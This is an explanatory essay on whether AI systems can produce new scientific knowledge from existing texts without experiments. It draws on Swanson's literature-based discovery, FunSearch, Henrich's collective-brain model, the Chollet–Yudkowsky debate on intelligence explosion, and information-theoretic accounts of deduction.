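# Whether AI systems can generate new knowledge from existing literature without experiment

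## What would count as new knowledge drawn from existing texts?

By 1990, one group of medical papers had reported that an infusion of the amino acid arginine makes the body release growth hormone. Another group had reported that growth hormone raises the blood level of somatomedin C, a hormone with several beneficial effects. As far as the published record shows, nobody had combined the two findings, which together suggest that arginine taken by mouth may raise somatomedin C.

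Conclusions of this kind can sit in scientific and technical records left by many people until a reader puts the pieces together. Don Swanson, the information scientist who drew the arginine conclusion, called them undiscovered public knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from text now take in far more of the record than any person could read in a lifetime. Whether they can produce findings nobody had from it without new measurements is disputed, partly because people use the word "new" for results of very different standing.

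### Four grades of result

A result may be new only to its reader. A chemist who asks an AI system about a neighbouring field and gets back a fact from a 1974 journal has learned something without adding to that field's knowledge.

A new hypothesis is a claim that nobody has recorded and that nobody yet has good enough grounds to accept. The arginine conclusion was one. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, wrote that joining two literatures in this way draws attention to a link that may be worth investigating, without proving it. Their caution is reasonable because both halves of the chain can be true and the conclusion still false. Swallowed arginine may act differently from infused arginine, and the rise in growth hormone may be too small or too short to matter.

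A new claim supported by existing evidence is stronger than a hypothesis because measurements already made, once brought together, give others enough reason to rely on it. A claim confirmed by new evidence has also survived an experiment, meaning a new measurement of the physical or social world made to test it. Medical researchers proposed a clinical trial as such a test for arginine. Only supported and confirmed claims count as findings, however ingenious a hypothesis may be.

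Existing texts can yield more than hypotheses. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five things that may lie unnoticed in publications: a refutation or qualification of a hypothesis, a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more premises, the combined weight of weak independent tests, a solution to an analogous problem, and a correlation between factors. The weak tests are already evidence about the claim itself, so collecting them can turn a hypothesis into a supported claim without new experiments, which an analogy usually cannot do.

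In practice, the line between supported and confirmed claims is blurred. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Zakharova observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that scientists mostly do not test these predictions one by one. They take them at face value for further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. Until then, the evidence for any single predicted shape is the program's success on other proteins.

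None of this settles whether a claim is new. That depends on the whole literature and on what people have thought but never printed, and nobody can search either completely. Swanson and Smalheiser confined themselves to the printed record and looked for pairs of literatures that neither cite each other nor are cited together. Automatic systems often use a weaker check. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, a 2026 paper on theories that language models write from retrieved papers, measures novelty only against the papers retrieved for the same query, because comparison with the full literature is impractical. A theory that scores high goes beyond those papers but may already have been published elsewhere. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that the developers of only 9 of 24 systems reported any method of checking novelty.

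How far an idea departs from its ingredients is a separate question. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, sorted 540 proposals for machine-learning experiments from 18 AI models into "tuned" (an existing recipe with new settings), "composed" (known parts in a new arrangement), "modified" (at least one part structurally changed) and "invented" (at least one part that exists nowhere in the literature). No proposal qualified as invented. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, similarly uses the verdict "new combination" for established ingredients in an apparently new arrangement. Its verdicts rest on AI readings and literature searches, and the later mathematical review did not repeat all of them. An idea with no new ingredient can still become a finding, as the arginine conclusion would have if a trial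 had succeeded.

### What a system can use in place of an experiment

Papers contain what their authors chose to report, but researchers can also use stored data to answer questions that the people who collected it never asked. Astronomers still make discoveries from decades-old Hubble Space Telescope observations. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) credit machine learning with finding previously missed patterns in such archives, but they also say that most advances in astronomy depend on new instruments and observations.

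It is less clear whether simulations produce new knowledge. A climate simulation computes what follows from equations and measurements. Sceptics therefore argue that it gives people only the consequences of what they already know, and that a reasoner with unlimited powers would learn nothing from it. The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position, which Khosrowi and Finn adopt as a minimum in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* She holds that a simulation result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists, and that it gives real knowledge to people who lack that other evidence or cannot see how it bears on the claim.

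Khosrowi and Finn think that a program trained on data may do more. They imagine one that has studied scans of many ancient pots and then fills in the missing parts of a broken one. Nobody has equations for how Iberian potters shaped their pots, so the program has to find the regularities itself, and people may be unable to find the same ones in the same scans. Its reconstruction could then serve as evidence of where the pot came from. They assume that the program has already proved accurate on pots whose true shape is known. The support for a real system, IberianVoxel, is weaker. Archaeologists judged its reconstructions to be in a correct Iberian style and rated them between good and very good, but these ratings measure plausibility and don't establish what the lost pieces looked like.

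Proof gives the firmest results. A correct proof from accepted axioms is enough to make a theorem a finding, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step by computer. Checking a proof and running code are computations, not experiments, since neither measures anything in the outside world. A correct theorem may not be new, however. One could count a theorem as new if it is missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, but *Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows that this rule admits trivial statements that an automatic routine can prove without any real idea, and ignores results that mathematicians have published in ordinary prose but never formalised.

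### What a language model learns, looks up and does

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual continuation and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that continuation more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the numbers reflect grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because all of these help prediction. For example, a program continuing a sentence about growth hormone does better if its numbers capture something of what growth hormone does. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international expert assessment,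 describes improvements as increasingly concentrated in this stage.

A trained model cannot reliably trace a statement to the papers behind it, may blend sources that disagree, and contains nothing published after its training text was collected. Retrieval makes up for part of this. A search tool finds passages in a database or on the web and adds them to the text the model is continuing, which affects its next words but doesn't change its underlying numbers. Retrieval could bring the two halves of the arginine case together in that text if the search finds passages from both literatures.

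An agent is a language model that works through many steps using tools such as search, code and files. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes how researchers use agents in mathematics and machine learning. A researcher provides an idea, a goal and a list of approaches that have already failed. The agent writes a detailed plan, turns the ideas into formal statements or code, runs the code, records and analyses the results, and updates a report and a to-do list before starting again. This lets it act on its own results, such as by changing its next attempt after a failed calculation. The researcher still reviews the work, confirms that it is original and decides whether it merits publication.

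Several scales rank AI systems by how much they do without a person, from answering single requests to choosing their own research problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale with six levels and warns that the levels do not measure scientific merit. An agent can run unattended for a week and produce a result that is new to its reader but already known to others.

### Whether an AI system can discover

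If an AI system produces a finding, it remains open whether the discoverer is the system or the people who built and ran it. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman (2025) use the term Cognitivist for the view that the answer depends on the discoverer's mind. Cognitivists require competence in the field, awareness of the strengths and limits of that competence, or knowledge broad enough to carry over from one problem to another. Duede and Friedman hold that these usually accompany discovery but are not essential to it. On their account, to discover is to reveal or close a gap in what is known. A discoverer reveals a gap by uncovering something that existing theory and expectation cannot accommodate, and closes one by answering a question that others have already posed clearly.

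Duede and Friedman use the discovery of pulsars as their human example. In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the chart recorder of a new radio telescope when she noticed what she called "scruff", bursts that recurred at a fixed interval from one patch of sky. She could not explain them, so she gathered more data and took the matter to Antony Hewish. The source proved to be a new kind of astronomical object. They argue that under a competence requirement she would not count as the discoverer, which they call absurd, but that under the gap account she would, because she exposed something for which astrophysics had no place.

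The example is less clear-cut than they need. Bell Burnell could tell that the signal differed from everything else on the recorder, and she had the sense to keep collecting data. A Cognitivist can call that a modest competence. The case still shows that a person can discover something before being able to say what it is.

The machine example concerns online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. One standard rule, first-fit, puts each item in the first bin with enough room. Another, best-fit, chooses the bin that would have the least room left over. Researchers built FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote small programs that score each bin for each arriving item. A second program used those scores to pack a test sequence of items, discarded invalid packings and rated the rest by the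 number of bins used. The system then gave the best programs back to the model as examples to improve on, and repeated the process for roughly a million rounds.

The resulting rule, which nobody had considered before, starts with a learned score for every bin that has room. It then takes the bin that best-fit would choose and changes its score from S to S × s − (r − s)⁴, where s is the size of the item and r is the room in the bin before the item goes in. The item goes into the bin that now has the highest score. The subtracted term grows steeply with the leftover space, so the tightest bin tends to keep the highest score only when the item nearly fills it. This avoids small gaps that no later item could fill.

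Duede and Friedman hold that FunSearch discovered the better rule. Mathematicians knew that better rules must exist but did not know what they were, and the system closed that gap without any awareness of its own competence or any general grasp of mathematics. The example covers only half of their account, since people had revealed the gap and also wrote the program that scored the attempts. It also depends on a distinction between discovering something and speeding up existing work, which is hard to draw. Duede and Friedman deny that a pocket calculator discovers anything, because it only speeds up work that people can in principle already do, but a critic may say the same of a million rounds of trial and scoring. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) places FunSearch low on its scale of autonomy and argues that the framework people supply limits the novelty of such systems.

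Duede and Friedman also raise a social objection to their own view, that a discoverer may need the standing to present a finding to the scientific community. Standing might mean being an inquirer whom others trust, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or holding the right credentials. They grant that present AI systems will typically fail this condition, but reply that standing is a historical convention that science could change. They point to Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever and whose colleagues rejected him. A complete outsider, they argue, could likewise make a discovery and be ignored. They thus distinguish making a discovery from getting credit for it, but they do not show who would answer for a machine's claim when others question it. They also accept that science would need new arrangements for some of the work that a human discoverer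 now does, such as explaining why a result matters.

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, holds that discovery requires competence and self-reflection that AI does not yet have, while Duede and Friedman hold that closing or revealing a gap is enough. Buccella (2026), in *AI cannot automate science*, doubts that AI will ever automate science. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a sceptic who can treat joint work by people and machines as discovery by people with a tool, while others credit the whole group, including the machines. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that experts would keep disagreeing because "novel" and "useful" are matters of judgement.

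## Does knowledge grow in single minds or across many people?

Bell Burnell and FunSearch both relied on things that other people had made. Some anthropologists go further and argue that inventions usually come from a connected population that shares and keeps what its members learn, rather than from one person. This view is known as the collective brain. On this view, even a gifted thinker working alone gets little further than the available ideas allow.

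*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023), a simulation study, lists several ways that having more people might help knowledge grow. A large group contains more people who might invent something. When many people know how to make a tool, a few deaths cannot erase the knowledge. Groups that meet can also combine their inventions. Researchers have found evidence both for and against a link between a population's size and the size of its toolkit.

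### A model of copying and loss

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled the idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, N people learn one craft, such as making fishhooks, and each person's skill is represented by a number. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the work of the most skilled person.

Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy, because watching someone carve a hook reveals only part of what the carver knows. The symbol α represents this typical loss. Learners also draw different conclusions from the same demonstration, so their results vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally, a lucky guess or useful mistake makes a learner better than the person they copied.

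Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies α below the skill of the best person, and its average lies 0.577β above its peak. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, an online tutorial, works through the algebra and simulates the model in code. In a group of N people, the best one stands above the average by about β ln N, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The people who copy that person then fall back, on average, by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the fall from the lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

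Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In a larger group, the best member is likely to be further ahead of the rest, and that lead can offset more copying loss. Skill holds steady when the lead exactly offsets the loss, at a group size of N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy craft with α/β = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it is e^8.423, or about 4,550. If β is 1, a group of 1,000 gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation in the easier craft and loses about 1.5 in the harder one.

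These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Henrich did not measure α or β for any real craft, though he hoped experimental archaeologists would. There is also a small flaw in his own illustration, in which a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns slow improvement in a complex skill into loss. By his formula, a skill with a ratio of 9 is already declining slightly at 4,000.

Under this model, a small group can fail to advance even if it has enough inventive people. Someone may reinvent a lost tool many times, but each time the next generation copies it imperfectly and the improvement fades.

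### Tasmania's lost tools

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle from Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land in between and cut the Tasmanians off. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the islanders' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of net.

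The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians once had more tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved a little over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different crafts. That gave him about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people, which is enough to maintain the easier craft above but far too few to maintain the harder one.

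The missing tools may not have been worth having on Tasmania's cold coast. Henrich tests this explanation by comparing Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on similar food in a colder place. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, fished with nets, and hunted seals and whales with detachable harpoons. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups on the continent. The comparison counts against the climate explanation, but the two places also differed in ways other than population size and contact.

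Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that Tasmanians lost their harder skills. Citing Claes Andersson and Dwight Read, they write that bone points are the only kind of artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which took more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also say they had seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed as they swam. The two sides therefore disagree about what the Tasmanians could do, as well as why.

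The evidence on fishing is equally problematic. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but some or all of the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich accepts that the Tasmanians may never have fished, but says his argument still holds because coastal peoples in similar climates relied on fish. However, his model explains the loss of a skill more directly than the failure to develop one.

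### Does the model hold elsewhere?

Everyone in Henrich's model copies the most skilled person, but real learners often don't. Vaesen and colleagues point to studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, the effect of population size disappears when everyone copies a parent or copies whatever most people do. Henrich had found that if learners copy the most skilled person only part of the time and their parents otherwise, the rate of change shrinks but the threshold stays the same. The two results are compatible, because population size matters in this model as long as some learners copy the most skilled person.

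The result also depends on what counts as a complex tool. Henrich means one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead uses Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much a tool's parts depend on one another. It finds that population then plays a much smaller role. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of gifted members by practising for longer.

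Comparisons across living or recent peoples give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Two supported population size, including Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's comparison of toolkits in 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania. The other six found no effect of population after accounting for the other explanations, and in four of those, only environmental risk was correlated with toolkit complexity. The effect of population may depend on how people get their food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population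 density does.

The comparisons on both sides have flaws. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can master difficult tools because they need not learn everything else. A link between population and complex tools could therefore come from specialisation rather than copying. However, Henrich's N includes neighbours from whom people learn, so a census of one group can seriously understate it, and a study that finds no effect of census numbers may have measured the wrong population.

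Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Mesoudi cites an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2013, which reported that group size influences cultural complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment with the opposite result. Participants made paper planes over a series of generations, and newcomers could learn from one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations with one predecessor but not with two or four, although the larger groups offered more varied planes and better ones to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that several examples at once had overloaded people's working memory, so that they copied less selectively.

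J. P. Martens replied that larger groups would have done better with some sign of whom to copy, such as a maker's prestige. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, who had run the experiment, called this plausible in *Reply to Martens* (2019) but wanted more evidence. Their result limits the collective-brain view more than it refutes it, because the learners in Henrich's model always know who is best. More examples help people who can pick out the good ones, but may hinder others.

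Contact between groups may matter as much as their size. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models separate populations that each build up their own inventions. Migration then combines these inventions, which leads to further ones that neither population had. Swanson's arginine case is similar, except that a reader rather than a migrant connected the two literatures.

### The burden of knowledge

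The growth of knowledge also makes it harder to add more, because every child starts from nothing and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute to a field. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or by taking on a narrower subject, in which case they need colleagues who know the rest. If the burden is real, the age at which inventors make their first invention and the size of teams should both rise over time. Longer formal schooling or grants that favour large groups could also cause these trends, so neither trend would prove the argument by itself.

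Henrich's equation leaves out this growing difficulty, because α stays the same however skilled people become. Mesoudi suggests letting α rise with average skill. Suppose α equals k times average skill, where k is how quickly learning gets harder. Growth then stops when average skill reaches β(0.577 + ln N)/k. Doubling the number of learners raises this ceiling by only 0.69β/k, since it depends on the logarithm of N, while halving k doubles it. In this version of the model, making existing knowledge easier to learn can raise the ceiling more than adding a great many people. This is directly relevant to AI systems, which take in text far faster than people do.

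### One machine against a civilisation

People have used the collective-brain view to argue against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better system, which builds a better one still, until AI far exceeds human abilities. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for machine learning, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

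Chollet argues that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. He says a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not use most of that gift, because there was no writing and little knowledge to learn. He adds that people with very high IQs today do not solve problems in proportion to their scores. In a conversation for AI Podcast's *What is Intelligence*, he described civilisation as a problem-solving system that works on a far greater scale than any individual.

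From this he infers that no single machine will outdo the process that produced it. He argues that countless people will create the first superhuman AI over a long time, and that this AI, like any single person, will be unable to design something smarter than itself on its own. He adds that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though each advance supplies better tools for the next, partly because researchers need more training and work in ever narrower fields. The writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in the *New Yorker* in 2021. *Until Its Time Comes*, a commentary that accepts much of his essay but not its conclusion, quotes his claim that self-improvement of this kind happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole".

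Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of Go collectively, and passed it on through records of past games and through strong players who taught the next generation. No person could have reinvented it alone and beaten a professional. AlphaGo started from recorded games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it was far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky also recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, guided by four chess masters. He argues that combining many minds adds less than their number suggests, because speech is a slow way to connect them.

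He answers the burden of knowledge in much the same way. Human brains cannot hold everything, and newborns cannot copy what their parents know, but these are limits of human biology that a machine need not share. He answers the argument from the limits of gifted people by noting that all human brains are very similar. The gap between Einstein and his neighbour is therefore weak evidence of how far a mind of another design could go, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to what humans can do.

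Chollet also appeals to a theorem that no method beats chance across all possible problems. MIRI points out in its reply that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds in which the past gives no clue to the future. In a world with regularities, one rule can work in many cases. For example, if a coin of unknown bias has come up heads h times and tails t times, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). This gives about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, and with enough tosses the rule works for any bias. A learner does need some experience of its surroundings, but it does not follow that it needs a great deal, or thirty years to collect it.

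These replies show that Chollet's general rule is false, because a single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned about a subject. But Go has fixed rules that determine who won, so a program can test millions of ideas without learning anything new about the outside world. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between Go and learning how to do science, including learning from papers and databases. His examples of one player beating many are all games, however, so they don't show what happens when only a measurement can settle who is right.

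Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about the pace of science, mostly without measuring it. Chollet says physics advanced about as much in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history and blames human bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks science has been speeding up, because its results lead to better instruments and computers for further research. He accepts that simulating many ordinary people at high speed would speed up discovery, but he expects most progress to keep coming from better tools. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things such as technological artefacts.

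### What changes for a machine that has read the records

Chollet's point about upbringing also holds for a language model. The model is trained on a large part of what civilisation has written down, and without that text it could do very little. But this dependence on past people is no reason to think that the model cannot find something they missed.

AI systems lighten the burden of knowledge, though not for everyone. One program can take in the literature on both arginine and growth hormone without two careers of training, and developers can copy it in full, which nobody can do with a scientist. In the version of the equation where the effort of learning rises, this corresponds to a smaller k. The people who check the program's output still have to know enough to tell a real finding from a plausible mistake, and they have more to judge when it produces more claims.

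Perfect copying also prevents improvement. In Henrich's equation, if α and β are both zero, average skill never changes, however many learners there are. Improvement requires attempts that differ and a way to tell which are better. FunSearch had both, so many attempts by one system could partly substitute for a large population. That does not show that many agents built on the same model would vary enough to do the same in open-ended research.

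Henrich's learners miss part of a skill even when they watch a craftsman at work. A program that has only the published account starts with less, because laboratory technique and judgement often go unwritten. Exact copying between machines cannot recover what was never written down.

Recognising the best example may be the hardest part to carry over to AI. In the paper-plane experiment, people gained nothing from better planes when they failed to copy selectively. A model can read thousands of papers, but the papers disagree and nothing in the text reliably marks which are right. In Go or bin packing, a computation can determine which solution is better. In medicine, published evidence is sometimes enough, as when many weak tests point the same way, but otherwise somebody has to run a trial.

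Yudkowsky's thought experiment is subject to this limit. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who may use computers but may not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI would then advance perhaps 50 times as fast. That guess concerns a field whose tests are mostly computations. A trial of oral arginine would still take as long as the human body takes to respond.

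## How can reasoning over known facts yield anything new?

Faster thinking might still draw more out of existing results, but an old objection in philosophy holds that this cannot produce anything new. In a valid deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, so the premises seem to contain it already. On this view, anyone who accepts that all mammals have lungs and that whales are mammals has already accepted that whales have lungs.

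### The scandal of deduction

The objection becomes precise if we measure a statement's information by how much it rules out. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) sets out the standard version, in which a statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A statement with a probability of one in eight carries three bits, and one that holds in every possible situation carries none. A conclusion Q follows from premises P exactly when "if P, then Q" holds in every possible situation. That conditional therefore carries no information, so the step from P to Q adds none.

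In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the scandal of deduction. If deduction adds no information, it is hard to see why anyone does mathematics. Carl Hempel had argued in 1945 that a theorem such as Pythagoras's is new only psychologically, because the axioms already contain it and people had failed to notice. Michael Dummett thought this kind of answer made deduction useless, because if accepting the axioms meant knowing all the theorems, mathematicians would only be writing down what they already knew.

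Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the difficulty comes from our notation, and that a better one would let us see at a glance what follows from what. For the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", a truth table comes close. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. But ten basic statements need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need about 10³⁰. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that most experts believe no method can settle all such cases quickly, because of a theorem Stephen Cook proved in 1971. For the richer logic that also handles "all" and "some", no mechanical method settles every case, however long it runs.

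Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information is everything the premises imply, so deduction cannot increase it. Surface information is what a definite procedure can extract, and deduction can increase it when an argument introduces new individuals. Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, reconstructed this scheme and concluded that it does not measure what deductions yield. The scheme also treats all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as trivial, which is hard to accept because such reasoning can be difficult.

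D'Agostino and Floridi keep the idea of degrees but base them on temporary assumptions. For example, the premises might be that a parcel is in the office or the van, and that Ana has signed for it in either case. To conclude that Ana has signed, a reasoner assumes first that the parcel is in the office and then that it is in the van, although the premises establish neither. A proof that must nest many such assumptions inside one another takes more work, and on their account its conclusion is more informative.

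Hempel's position is a weaker objection to AI discovery than it seems, because a proved theorem that everyone in the field had missed still counts as a finding, however philosophers classify its novelty.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has its own version of the objection. Let X be the thing researchers want to know about, D the data they have, and Z anything they compute from D. The data processing inequality states that

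I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

I(X; D) is the mutual information between X and D, the amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X | D), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before D is known, in bits, and H(X | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If an infection is equally likely to come from any of eight strains of bacteria, and a test narrows them down to two equally likely ones, uncertainty falls from three bits to one. The test therefore supplies two bits, and no analysis of its result can supply the third.

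The inequality holds if Z depends on X only through D. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z provides no further information about X once D is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D). Adding random guesses does not help, since random numbers carry no information about X.

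Li and colleagues use the inequality to explain why language models often get worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. In one case, a model judged whether replies met criteria it had to infer, and its earlier judgements became its next training data. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them in each round and eventually rejected nearly all. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) similarly argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that, even with unlimited samples and perfect training, a model that only imitates its predecessor ends up identical to it.

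A reader can still learn something by combining papers. Suppose one paper gives the weight of a full crate and another gives the weight of the same crate empty. Neither gives the weight of the contents, but a reader can find it by subtracting. For someone who has both papers, the upper limit on information about X is I(X; D₁, D₂), which can be much larger than the information in either paper alone. The arginine case works the same way, except that its conclusion is less certain.

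The inequality also treats everything that follows from the data as already available, which would be true of a reasoner with unlimited time.

### What a limited reasoner can get from the same facts

The number 8051 is the product of two primes. In the sense used by information theory, anyone who has been given the number has no uncertainty left about which primes they are, because only one pair is possible. Most people still have to work it out. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before finding that 83 divides 8051 and leaves 97. There is a quicker way for anyone who notices that 8051 is 49 less than 8100:

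8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Both methods teach a person something new without measuring anything. The second also shows that writing a problem down in a good way can save a lot of work. Checking a proposed pair of prime factors takes one multiplication. This is still easy when the primes are hundreds of digits long, but no publicly known method can quickly find such primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty.

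Zenil and colleagues offer a search example that puts numbers on the gap between having information and reaching it. Applied to reading, it might involve 1,024 papers, exactly one of which contains a particular result. The pile as a whole settles which paper it is, and that answer is worth 10 bits. A reader who has opened b of n papers has, on average, learned

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

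bits. After half the pile, this comes to 5.5. Half the time the reader has found the paper and has all 10 bits, and otherwise the reader has only halved the possibilities, which is worth one bit. The pile never changes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the reasoner's limits into account. They begin with a set V of the prediction methods that the reasoner is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers Y, and its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves when it has the text X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without it. Usable information is the difference:

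I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose an intercepted coded message reveals whether an army will attack, and the odds are even. A reader who cannot break the code can predict the attack with no more than 50% accuracy, with or without the message, so the usable information is zero. Once somebody decrypts the message, the same reader can predict with certainty, and the usable information is one bit. Usable information is never negative on average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative in a single case, when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the text.

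Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, which is a little misleading. The coded message always carried one bit of ordinary mutual information, and decryption did not increase it. Xu and colleagues measure a different quantity, which becomes ordinary mutual information if V includes every possible method, and the apparent gain then disappears.

Usable information depends on having a question in mind. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure there is to learn in a body of data, whatever the question. They consider every program that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to the data. For each one, they add the length of the program, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help:

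|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The best program, P*, has the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits measure what still looks random within the time limit. A repeating string has low epiplexity because a short program captures it. Pure noise also has low epiplexity because it has no pattern for a longer program to capture. Data have high epiplexity when they contain many regularities that take a long program to describe.

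To test the idea, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the last row almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and a reasoner with unlimited time could apply any of them.

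In chess, a more familiar case, AlphaZero learned from only the rules and self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, and ended up with megabytes of learned structure about how to play well. How much there is to learn also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can fall sharply if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

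These measures explain how a limited reasoner can learn something from computation without new data, but they do not show whether it is worth learning. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. The structure may also misdescribe the world, since a simulation built on a false theory of the climate could produce intricate, learnable patterns.

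### Five hundred billion pairs

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2) and about 167 quadrillion groups of three. A person who considered one pair every second, without sleeping, would need about 16,000 years to get through the pairs. Since the arginine conclusion needed only two findings, people have probably missed others like it.

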